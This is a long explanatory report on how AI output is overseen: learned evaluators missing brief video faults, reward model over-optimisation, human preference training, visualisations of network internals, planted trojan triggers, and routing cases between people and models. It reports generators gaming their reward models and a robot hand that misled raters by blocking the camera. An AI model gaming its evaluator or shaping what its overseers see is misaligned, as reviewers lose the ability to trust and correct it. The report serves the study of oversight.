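If a learned evaluator misses a cup rising before the gripper touches it, it may not have received the frame that shows this, it may have received the frame but not used it, or it may have learned from ratings that didn't cover such faults. These causes need different fixes, so researchers separate them by changing one thing at a time, such as the number of frames or the training labels.

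### Frames and details that never reach the model

Before a vision-language model processes a video, software picks some of the frames, usually at even intervals, and often shrinks them. A vision encoder turns small patches of each frame into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into tokens, the same form in which the language model receives words. The number of tokens is limited, so using more frames leaves less detail for each. In one example from *LDDR*, a 2026 frame-sampling method of the same name kept the frame that answered a question but stored it in less detail than a simpler version did. The model then answered wrongly, possibly because of the lost detail.

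If a video evaluator samples f evenly spaced frames per second, the chance that at least one frame shows an event lasting t seconds is f × t, up to a maximum of 1. At one frame per second, a fault that lasts a fifth of a second has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a ball changing direction. In a sample they timed, 88% of the events lasted a second or less. People answered 84% of a subset correctly, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%. Models got credit for a multiple-choice question only if they chose the right option each time the researchers reshuffled the options.

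Sparse frame sampling explains only some of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, but was 36.6% at sixteen. Two annotators also checked the frames given to open models. At eight frames per second, the frames contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

The same doubt applies to model judges. *KeyFrame-Compass*, a 2026 test of video generators, reports that a judge gave nearly the same scores at eight, four and two frames per second. That suggests stable scoring, but a judge that makes little use of the extra frames would also produce this result. At two frames per second, most faults shorter than a quarter of a second would not appear in any frame.

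Detail can also disappear in the connector. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared image features before and after the connector. Models tended to struggle with questions about the parts of an image that had lost the most information.

### Content that exists only in motion

SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos, tests whether models can combine frames at all. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, hid words, objects and moving scenes in black-and-white noise. For words and objects, the brightness of the pixel at (x, y) at time t is

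F(x, y, t) = A(x, y + vt) inside the shape

F(x, y, t) = B(x, y − vt) outside it

where A and B are separate random patterns and v is their speed. Each frame looks like noise. When the video plays, the patterns slide in opposite directions and people see the shape, because they group things that move together.

Six people identified 98% of the videos. Every model scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then showed 120 of the videos to three people at a range of frame rates, and tested four models over the same range.

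| Frames per second | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 13% | 0% |
| 10 | 59% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 96% | 0% |

People also fail when the videos are sampled at one frame per second, a common rate for video models, because sampling at that rate removes the content. Models still fail at 30 frames per second, when the content is present, so sampling cannot be the only cause. Too little training on such videos may be another. Two models trained on 400 of them still scored 0% on others, but that is a small training set, and a larger one might have helped.

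The most informative test used ordinary motion-estimation software to draw the outlines of moving regions onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose to 59% and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 52%, although both stayed below 4% on moving scenes. The models could often name a shape once it was visible in a single frame, but they lacked a way to extract it by comparing frames.

Newer models have the same difficulty. The bot-detection test by Zhang and colleagues, published in September 2026, includes four-character strings made of dots that move in the opposite direction to the background. People chose the right string out of six every time. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 12% and 21.5%, where guessing would give 16.7%. The models received ten frames per second, a rate at which people could read only 36% of the words in SpookyBench, so the low frame rate may have reduced the models'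 scores here too.

### Evidence that the model holds but does not use

Researchers can check whether a model retains information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. If the model calls a red traffic light green but the probe can still identify it as red, the model had the information and failed to use it.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, applied this to questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A probe can also be right for the wrong reasons, for instance by guessing that a banana is yellow. To allow for this, they derived a lower bound on the true share,

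1 − m/m₋

where m is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and m₋ is the same share after the researchers make the object harder to see, for example by blurring it. A probe that guesses will often keep reporting evidence after the blurring. That makes m₋ small and lowers the bound. The bounds came out at 77.5% and 61%, so unused evidence was the main cause of error even on cautious assumptions.

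Increasing the models' attention to the relevant object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. Both models are small and the questions are simple, so the percentages may not hold for a frontier model that grades video.

*Response Wide Shut?*, a 2025 probing study, attributes counting failures in the vision-language models it tested to the language part of the models, but finds that their vision encoders had already failed to capture how objects were arranged. A better encoder would therefore help with arrangement but do little for counting.

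### Labels that never single out the fault

Researchers can test whether missing labels are the cause by adding the labels and checking whether the evaluator can then detect the fault. Results for Japanese accents and counting both support this explanation. A scorer trained on deliberately misplaced Japanese accents learned to rank these errors. Practice at counting helped a small model overtake GPT-5.5, though the small model's developers had also changed how it used image details.

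Training can also make a model discard information it doesn't need to match its labels. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) used a probe to find where a vision encoder represents camera movement. The probe worked best on an early layer and worse on later ones, whose features are closer to the meaning of the picture. Captions usually describe what a picture contains, so training an encoder to match them does little to preserve information about how the camera moved.

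The remedy is limited because someone must notice a fault before anyone can label it. People noticed the accent errors at once, but a fault that appears only in the next generation of synthesisers has no labels yet.

### One number for several qualities

Many evaluators return a single score, which behaves roughly like a weighted average of several qualities. Suppose an evaluator averages marks out of 10 for sharpness, colour, layout and faithfulness to the prompt. An image with 7 for each scores 7. An image with 10, 10, 8 and 1 scores 7.25, so it ranks higher even though it barely shows what the user asked for.

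*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example from a generator trained to maximise HPSv3, a reward model for images. The prompt was only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The generator added a person, and the picture still received a high score. Scoring each requirement separately showed that the picture looked good but failed on the details of the prompt.

A single score can still reveal a fault. Listeners in the Japanese experiment also gave each clip one rating, and it fell by almost two points when the accents were wrong. With a single score, developers can't see which quality fell, and a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another, but the format alone doesn't explain why a score fails to change.

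### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that usually leads to the right answer but isn't what makes it right. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues reported that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied heavily on texture. Such a classifier might label a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin "elephant". Training that made networks rely more on shape also made them more accurate and robust.

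*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 newer models with people on that study's black silhouettes, which have no texture. The comparison was part of a set of tests on Gestalt grouping, the way people organise parts into wholes. Ten people had chosen among 16 labels, such as "bear" or "bicycle", and were right 72% of the time. On the 80 test images, 34 of the models did better. Fifteen of the 45 were encoders whose answers came from a simple classifier built on other silhouettes, so they had some exposure to this kind of image. Even so, a simple preference for texture no longer describes most current models.

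The study also measured whether models fail on the same pictures as people, by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong. Two observers who are each right 72% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of pictures by chance, which gives a kappa of 0. Pairs of people averaged 0.49. Of the 34 models more accurate than people, only four reached this level, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 had a median of 78% of the human level, so their errors overlapped considerably with people's, but less than people's errors overlapped with each other's. A developer who looks only at accuracy could therefore choose a model that beats people on average but still fails on some pictures that most people find easy.

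Video models often report what normally happens instead of what the footage shows. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, but only 31% of temporal ones, such as a reversed action. Models often described reversed or shuffled footage as an ordinary sequence of events. Judges of generated video made a similar error, leaving impossible events out of their descriptions.

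Test scores can hide such shortcuts. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, gradually blurred the images in twelve benchmarks. A substantial share of the models' answers never changed and still counted as correct, so they did not depend on the details the blur removed.

### Training against an evaluator

A missed fault does more damage once a developer optimises outputs for the evaluator's score. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, where a model produces n outputs and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as n grows.

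Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model for text stood in for people. Its preferences served as training labels for smaller reward models. The researchers selected answers with a small model and scored the winners with the gold one. For best-of-n selection, the results fitted

R = d(α − βd), with d = √[ln n − (n − 1)/n]

Here R is the average gold score of the selected answers, on a scale where unselected answers average 0. The distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the model normally produces. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the small model's errors reduce that rate. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

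With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| Outputs to choose from (n) | d | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small model's own score keeps rising because a larger set of outputs is more likely to include one it scores highly. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress while quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it still held up to 60,000.

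Random error in an evaluator's scores can explain why quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why quality falls as the score rises. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. A fall requires something else, such as unusual outputs that the evaluator greatly overrates because its training included nothing like them.

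Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since derived a scaling law that includes the amount of preference data and closely fits the paper's experiments, which also used a large model in place of people. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline when developers trained models directly on preferences.

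The clearest recent cases come from image generation:

- *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator rewarded for lettering that text-reading software could recognise. It reached the maximum score of 1.0 by making the text so large that it dominated the picture, at the expense of detail and of the rest of the prompt.
- *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore, a model of human preferences, tends to sacrifice image quality.
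- *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that scores can rise while people judge the images to be worse. Developers often stop training early to avoid this, which limits the damage but leaves the evaluator's weakness in place.

Training on a learned evaluator doesn't always go wrong, since people clearly preferred the conversational speech model trained on GSRM's scores.

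Human raters can be exploited in the same way, because their approval is also a stand-in for what the developer wants. The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object was trained on human ratings, and it earned approval without grasping the object. Generators trained on people's ratings could likewise learn to produce whatever people misjudge, such as average-looking faces or louder speech. People supply far fewer ratings than a model can, which limits how hard a developer can optimise against them directly. But a reward model trained on their ratings learns their mistakes and can repeat them millions of times.

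### Why a second model may not help

Adding a second judge helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If each misses a share m of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, they both miss

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 9% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 22%, so the second judge catches only about a quarter of the faults the first one misses.

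Models from different companies can share a weakness even when their parts differ. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined six models, which did not all use the same vision encoder, on images where a visible change tended not to alter the model's answer. For every model, a probe detected the change 66 to 71 percentage points more often than the answer changed. The models tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense also shared a few causes of failure.

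If the input lacks the evidence, every judge that receives it can only guess, and a vote among them is still a guess. A different kind of tool can help, as in SpookyBench, where decades-old motion-estimation software supplied information that none of the models could extract. Training a generator against two judges also pushes it towards the faults that both miss.

### Whether the gaps are temporary

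These could all be engineering limits that better input and more data will remove, and much of the evidence supports that view. Face-matching algorithms had overtaken the median forensic examiner by 2017, and GPT-6 Astra solved three times as many of HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Networks' motion perception has also improved when researchers designed for it. Kumar and Giese tested the two pathways of their network separately on videos without visible shape. The appearance pathway alone scored 25% on dense noise and 20% on sparse dots, where guessing gives 20%. The motion pathway alone scored 68% and 61%, almost as much as the full network, although it had trained only on ordinary videos. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a video language model. The trained model scored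 58% on a test built to require motion, but only 13%, the level of guessing, when the frames were in random order. Neither result suggests a fundamental limit on networks' motion perception.

Increasing model size alone has helped less. In the REVEAL stress tests, moving from the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL raised detection of spatial anomalies from 19% to 56%, but detection of temporal anomalies stayed at about 3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped improving when given more than five frames per second. These results suggest that closing the gaps will take specific work, which may still succeed.

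The known gaps in perception look temporary. Lost frames, missing labels and absent motion pathways each have a remedy that has worked at least once, and the newest models may already have closed some of the gaps measured here.

Over-optimisation seems more likely to persist. Better evaluators lower β and move the peak further out, but the curve still turns down for any β above zero. Stronger generators and longer training also push further along the curve. The resulting faults are those the current evaluator overrates, so human ratings collected before training may contain no examples of them. Developers can find these faults only by having people, or some other independent check, examine the trained generator's output.

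## Turning AI behaviour into something people can see or hear

Few people could spot a limp in a table of a walking robot's joint angles, but most would notice it in an animation made from the same numbers. Developers can use this ability by converting evidence about an AI system into movement, pictures or sound. Researchers have tried this with the behaviour of simulated robots and the inner workings of image-recognition networks, and the results have been very uneven.

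### Teaching a backflip by comparing clips

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without a formula for good behaviour. Training repeated four steps:

1. The network controlling the robot acted in the simulator, at first randomly.
2. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The person could also call them equal or decline to compare them.
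3. A reward model learned to predict such choices.
4. The control network learned to earn more of the predicted reward.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. People sometimes make mistakes, so the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

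People can easily recognise a backflip, even though it is hard to specify in code. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves but hired contractors for eight standard robot tasks. The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and after 700 comparisons the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Specific instructions could help contractors, as they helped some model judges. When the researchers told contractors to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, the robot learned better from their choices than from simulated choices based on the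 true reward.

Showing movement also helped. In the robot tasks, the reward model learned much more from comparisons of clips than from the same number of comparisons of single frames.

People also had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons made at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably contained few such rallies for people to reject.

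### What the camera hides

The same project produced the robot hand that won people's approval without grasping anything. It had learned to stay between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it had a grip. OpenAI reports that the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Training that reinforced whatever people approved of was enough to produce the hand's misleading behaviour, without any intention to deceive. More raters watching the same film would probably have made the same mistake, but a second camera could have exposed it.

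Some faults can't be seen from any viewpoint. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because viewers can't see torque. This was reasonable in a simulator, but large torques can damage a real robot, and people who saw only videos of it could not reliably teach it to avoid them. A developer would have to display the torque on screen or limit it with an ordinary program.

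A clip also leaves out what happened before and after it. In the video game Q\*bert, the system did not learn to finish the first level from human comparisons, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

### Point-light figures made by language models

BioMotion Arena uses people's skill with point-light displays to compare AI models. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 53 models to write a program that animates 15 white dots as a person performing an action. The prompts covered ten actions, such as walking, bowing and rolling forward, and some also specified the person's sex, weight or mood, or the direction of movement, making 90 variants in all. Models that accept images also received one frame of a correct animation.

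Viewers saw animations from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers collected more than 45,000 votes from 53 people and converted them into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The Elo formula has the same form as the one used for the backflip but a different scale. A model with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%.

To check the votes, two experts judged 150 of the comparisons, all of which involved OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o judged them as well.

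| Agreement between | o3 against Qwen3-32B | o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 95% | 96% |
| Voters and each expert | 84% and 86% | 89% and 87% |
| Voters and GPT-4o | 83% | 87% |

The agreement is well above the baseline of always choosing o3, which would have matched the voters about 62% of the time in comparisons with Qwen and 67% in comparisons with Gemini. Voters without expertise can evidently judge these animations much as experts do.

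GPT-4o's judgements matched the voters' almost as well as the experts' did, even though it did little better than guessing when Kadambi and colleagues asked it to name actions in point-light films. This may be because many of the generated animations were obviously bad. When comparing models specialised in code, voters chose "both are bad" 79% of the time on basic actions and 95% on the more detailed variants. A judge doesn't need a fine sense of movement to prefer a rough human figure to dots going round in a circle. People's advantage might grow once most animations are nearly right.

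The ranking measures how well models write code that produces plausible-looking movement. It correlates at 0.82 with scores on a difficult coding test and at 0.78 with ratings on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues interpret the failures as poor understanding of how bodies move, but a model could understand walking and still write faulty code, or copy a published formula for walking without understanding it. Voters also couldn't see a fault that doesn't affect the dots, such as a security flaw in the program. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

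### Pictures of what a network responds to

Researchers have also tried to make a network's internal activity visible. An image-recognition network contains thousands of units, each of which produces a number, its activation, that depends on the image. In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise one unit's activation:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η is the size of each step. Extra constraints keep the image from looking like noise. If the final image is full of dog-like eyes, the unit may respond to eyes. A simpler method is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most.

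Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthetic pictures help people predict how a unit in a neural network will respond to an image in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants studied reference pictures for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the reference pictures were synthetic and 92% when they were natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with natural photographs. Experts on these networks did no better than other people.

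The photographs had been meant only as a baseline. Supporters of synthetic pictures could reply that photographs contain misleading coincidences. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, for example, so photographs may not reveal whether the unit responds to the eyes or the face. A synthetic picture should show only the feature that activates the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different patch in each and asked participants which copy would still activate the unit more. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic pictures, 66–67% with natural photographs or other kinds of reference picture, and 60% with no reference pictures. The synthetic pictures helped a little, about as much as the alternatives did.

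A much larger experiment showed that this understanding is mostly limited to the images that activate a unit most and least. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. With natural photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and neither larger networks nor more training data helped. These questions used the photographs that activated a unit most and least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures it was close to chance.

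Even the earlier scores were too high. Participants usually saw the pictures that activated the unit least as well as those that activated it most, so they could answer by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the most activating pictures with nearly uninformative ones, and people were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. The first network had previously looked easier to understand, with 83% against 80%, but the second scored further above its baseline.

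Colin and colleagues then designed a test that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. It used features, each a combination of units that should represent a single concept. Participants saw synthetic pictures, photographs and heatmaps for a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical score was 86 for a network trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size.

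In a separate task, participants described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score. Pictures can evidently give people a feeling of understanding that their predictions don't justify.

Newer visualisation methods may do better. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 people compared several methods, and their descriptions of the new method's pictures were considerably closer to the correct concepts. These pictures are easier to recognise, but an overseer also needs to know whether they help people find faults in a network.

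### Finding faults that researchers planted

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a network by training it to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain trigger. For example, it often labelled a picture containing a fork as a cicada. The triggers were small patches, everyday objects or styles applied to a whole image, such as a jelly-bean texture.

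Nine methods produced pictures meant to reveal the triggers. Natural photographs are less useful for this, because a collection without the trigger cannot reveal it. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

No single method raised people's average accuracy above 50%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Corrected for guessing, that is at most 43%. No method worked well for the style triggers. Combining all the methods gave the best result, but the improvement was not statistically significant. People did better than CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so human viewers were still useful.

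The test was easier than real oversight in at least two ways. Inspectors don't normally have a list containing the right answer, and networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. A later contest on the same faults set a new record, but its organisers concluded that helping people diagnose such faults reliably was still difficult (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

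### Data as faces and as sound

In 1973 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed drawing each record in a dataset as a cartoon face. One variable might set the width of the mouth, and another the slant of the eyebrows. An unusual record should then stand out as an odd-looking face. For an AI system, each face could summarise one run, with features that represent measures such as speed and error count.

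People's skill with real faces may not transfer to Chernoff faces, which show each variable in a record as a facial feature. People tend to see a face as a whole, which could help them notice that a record is unusual but make it harder to tell which variable is responsible. The designer's choice of feature for each variable also matters, because viewers may notice a change in the mouth more readily than an equal change in the ears. In experiments published in 2000, Morris, Ebert and Rheingans found that viewers had to inspect the faces one after another to find an odd one.

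Evidence from medicine is more encouraging for sound. Some patients have seizures without convulsions, which doctors can detect from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Reading the traces takes training. *Brain Stethoscope Study Manuscript* (Parvizi and Gururangan, 2018) reports a study that converted EEGs to sound. Medical students and nurses watched a four-minute training video, then listened to 15-second samples. The table combines their detection rates with the specificity figures in HospiMedica's *Brain Stethoscope Detects Silent Epileptic Seizures*. Specificity is the share of recordings without the target pattern that listeners correctly judged not to have it.

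| | Seizures detected | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, by ear | 98% | 85% |
| Nurses, by ear | 95% | 82% |
| Medical students, by eye | 76% | 65% |
| Neurologists, by eye | 88% | 90% |

The clearest comparison is between the two groups of students. Those who listened detected more seizures and raised fewer false alarms than the other group, so they were not just readier to answer "seizure". Neurologists missed more seizures than the listeners but raised fewer false alarms, so part of that difference may be that neurologists needed stronger evidence before answering "seizure".

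Only seven of the 84 recordings contained seizures, so the detection rates are imprecise. According to The Hospitalist, two of the investigators invented the method and cofounded a company that licensed it. The Hospitalist also reports that listeners would miss a seizure confined to a part of the brain that the selected channels don't cover.

The study shows that a good conversion to sound can let beginners hear a pattern that otherwise takes training to see. Seizures suit sound well because they are rhythmic and change over time. A developer who wanted to listen to an AI system's activity would first have to show that the system's faults also produce a distinctive sound.

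### Conditions for relying on a conversion

The fault has to survive the conversion. Suppose a share s of faults leaves a visible or audible trace, and each reviewer notices a share h of those. If reviewers' misses are independent, n reviewers together catch

s × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ]

With s = 0.6 and h = 0.8, one reviewer catches 48% of all faults and three catch 59.5%. No number of reviewers can catch more than 60%. To catch more, the developer needs another camera, another channel or a direct measurement, such as a contact sensor on the robot hand.

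The system under review must not control the display. The robot hand changed what people saw just by moving. In BioMotion Arena, models write the animations themselves, which is fine when people are rating the animation. But if a model animated a record of its own past actions, viewers would see only what it included. Independent software should therefore draw the display from logs that the model cannot edit, and someone other than the model should choose which moments to show. Pictures of a network's units can also be manipulated. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who can modify a network can make its feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

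Developers also need to measure how well people detect faults, because confidence and attractive pictures are poor guides. They should plant faults in the system itself, before the conversion. A fault drawn directly into the display tests only whether reviewers notice it (h), not how many faults are lost in the conversion (s). The test also needs fault-free examples to measure false alarms, and a comparison group that works from the original data. The seizure study needed such a group to show that sound helped the students.

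## Deciding which cases go to a person

A display that makes faults easy to see or hear helps only if someone uses it. Developers can't have people check everything, so they have to decide which items a person should judge and which to leave to a learned evaluator. This is called routing, and the program that does it, the router, has to assign each item before anyone knows the right answer.

### The ideal rule

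For an item x, let h(x) be the chance that a person would judge it correctly, m(x) the same chance for the model, and c the cost of asking the person. The router should ask the person when

h(x) − c > m(x)

The cost, c, has to be in the same units as accuracy. If c is 0.05, the developer will pay for a person's time only if asking that person raises the chance of a correct judgement by more than five percentage points. If the model has an 80% chance of being right about a clip, the developer should ask a person who has a 90% chance, but not one who has an 83% chance.

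The decision to send an item to a person should depend on whether the person is more likely than the model to judge it correctly, however hard the item is. If the model has a 55% chance of being right and the person has a 50% chance, the model should judge the item.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm, the router should instead compare the expected losses from the two judges' errors. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) applies a penalty β whenever a person is asked, and a further penalty α if the person is wrong. A developer with a fixed number of reviewers can raise β until the number of items sent to them fits their working hours.

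Nobody knows h(x) or m(x) exactly, so every practical method estimates them. The simplest method uses the model's own confidence as m(x) and sends a case to a person when that confidence falls below a threshold. Another estimates both from how well people and the model have done on the same type of task.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence assumes that the person is equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called their approach learning to defer. In their example, a model detects melanoma but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They tested the approach on simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get.

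Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built deferral into the classifier itself. Their network has one output for each possible label and an extra output for "defer". For each training example, it minimises

L = −log p(correct label) − a × log p(defer)

where a is 1 if the person labelled that example correctly and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough network, p(defer) becomes h/(1 + h), and the output for the best label becomes m/(1 + h). "Defer" is therefore the largest output exactly when h is greater than m, which is the ideal rule with no cost of asking.

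They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. To simulate a typical person, they drew one label at random from the 50 that crowdworkers had given each photograph. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time overall, but more often about horses (98%) than cats (91%). The table compares joint training with a method that trains the classifier separately, estimates the person's reliability, and gives each photograph to whichever of the two it estimates is more likely to be right.

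| Method | Photographs the classifier labelled | Classifier's accuracy on those | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare confidence | 79% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Joint training | 52% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Comparing confidence did no better than having the person classify every photograph. Joint training did about one point better, because the classifier handled fewer photographs and was nearly always right about them. But a well-tuned network of the same type can reach 96.2% with no human help, only slightly below the jointly trained classifier and person together.

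Joint training requires items with both a known correct answer and a person's answer. The researchers had human labels for only 5,000 of the training photographs, so they trained another network to predict whether a person would be right about the other 50,000. Oversight teams would probably need a similar shortcut, since human answers are expensive to collect.

A router can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. In an experiment on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag found that harmless tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged more often than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier, 3 for the simulated person, and 45 when a router chose between them by confidence. Developers therefore need to test the combined system as well as its parts.

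*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later versions that choose among several experts, each with its own cost. An oversight system could use this approach to choose between a native listener, a forensic examiner and a specialised detector.

### How much a perfect router could gain

Shi and colleagues published the largest study of routing for AI safety in October 2026. It uses 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some are about whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive. Others test factual knowledge, reasoning or predictions of which reply a user preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. For each question, three people answered without help, three others with one kind of AI assistance, and three more with a second kind. The most common answer in a group of three counts as the human answer.

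Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong. The risk is the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. The table gives the results for unassisted people and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
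| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Replacing the model with people everywhere would add the opportunity and subtract the risk, giving 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%. A perfect router would use people only where they correct the model, so it would gain the full 12.7 points and reach 78.0%. Its advantage over the model alone or people alone, whichever is better, always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

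A real router sends people some share u of the opportunity questions and some share v of the risk questions. Its accuracy is

65.3 + 12.7u − 15.5v

If the system sends half of the opportunity questions and a fifth of the risk questions to a person, it scores 68.6%. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it sends the same share of each, and every question it sends lowers its expected accuracy.

The perfect router's 78.0% also includes lucky guesses. When a person and a model both guess on a question with two options, the person will be right and the model wrong a quarter of the time. The perfect router gains by sending these questions to the person, but no real router could predict which ones they are. A real router's ceiling is therefore below 78.0%, though the data don't show by how much.

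The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so people had more room to help than they would in everyday use. The raters were also online workers, not specialists, and stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 now exist.

People still complemented a model better than another model did. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's. On a test set of 3,163 questions, a perfect router choosing between the two models would score 74.9%, while one choosing between people and either model would score at least 78.1%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

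### What real routers achieved

Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the confidence measure, how they adjusted that measure, and the pairing of people and model. In each configuration, they tested several routing policies, such as choosing whichever source, people or model, was more confident, or sending people every case below a confidence threshold. Even the best policy in each configuration, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

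That average gives small and large datasets equal weight and compares each router with whichever source was better on that dataset. Results pooled over all the test questions are slightly more favourable. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, unassisted people 64.6% and the best router for this pair 68.0%. A perfect router would have scored 79.1%, so the best router achieved only about a twelfth of the possible gain over Sonnet alone.

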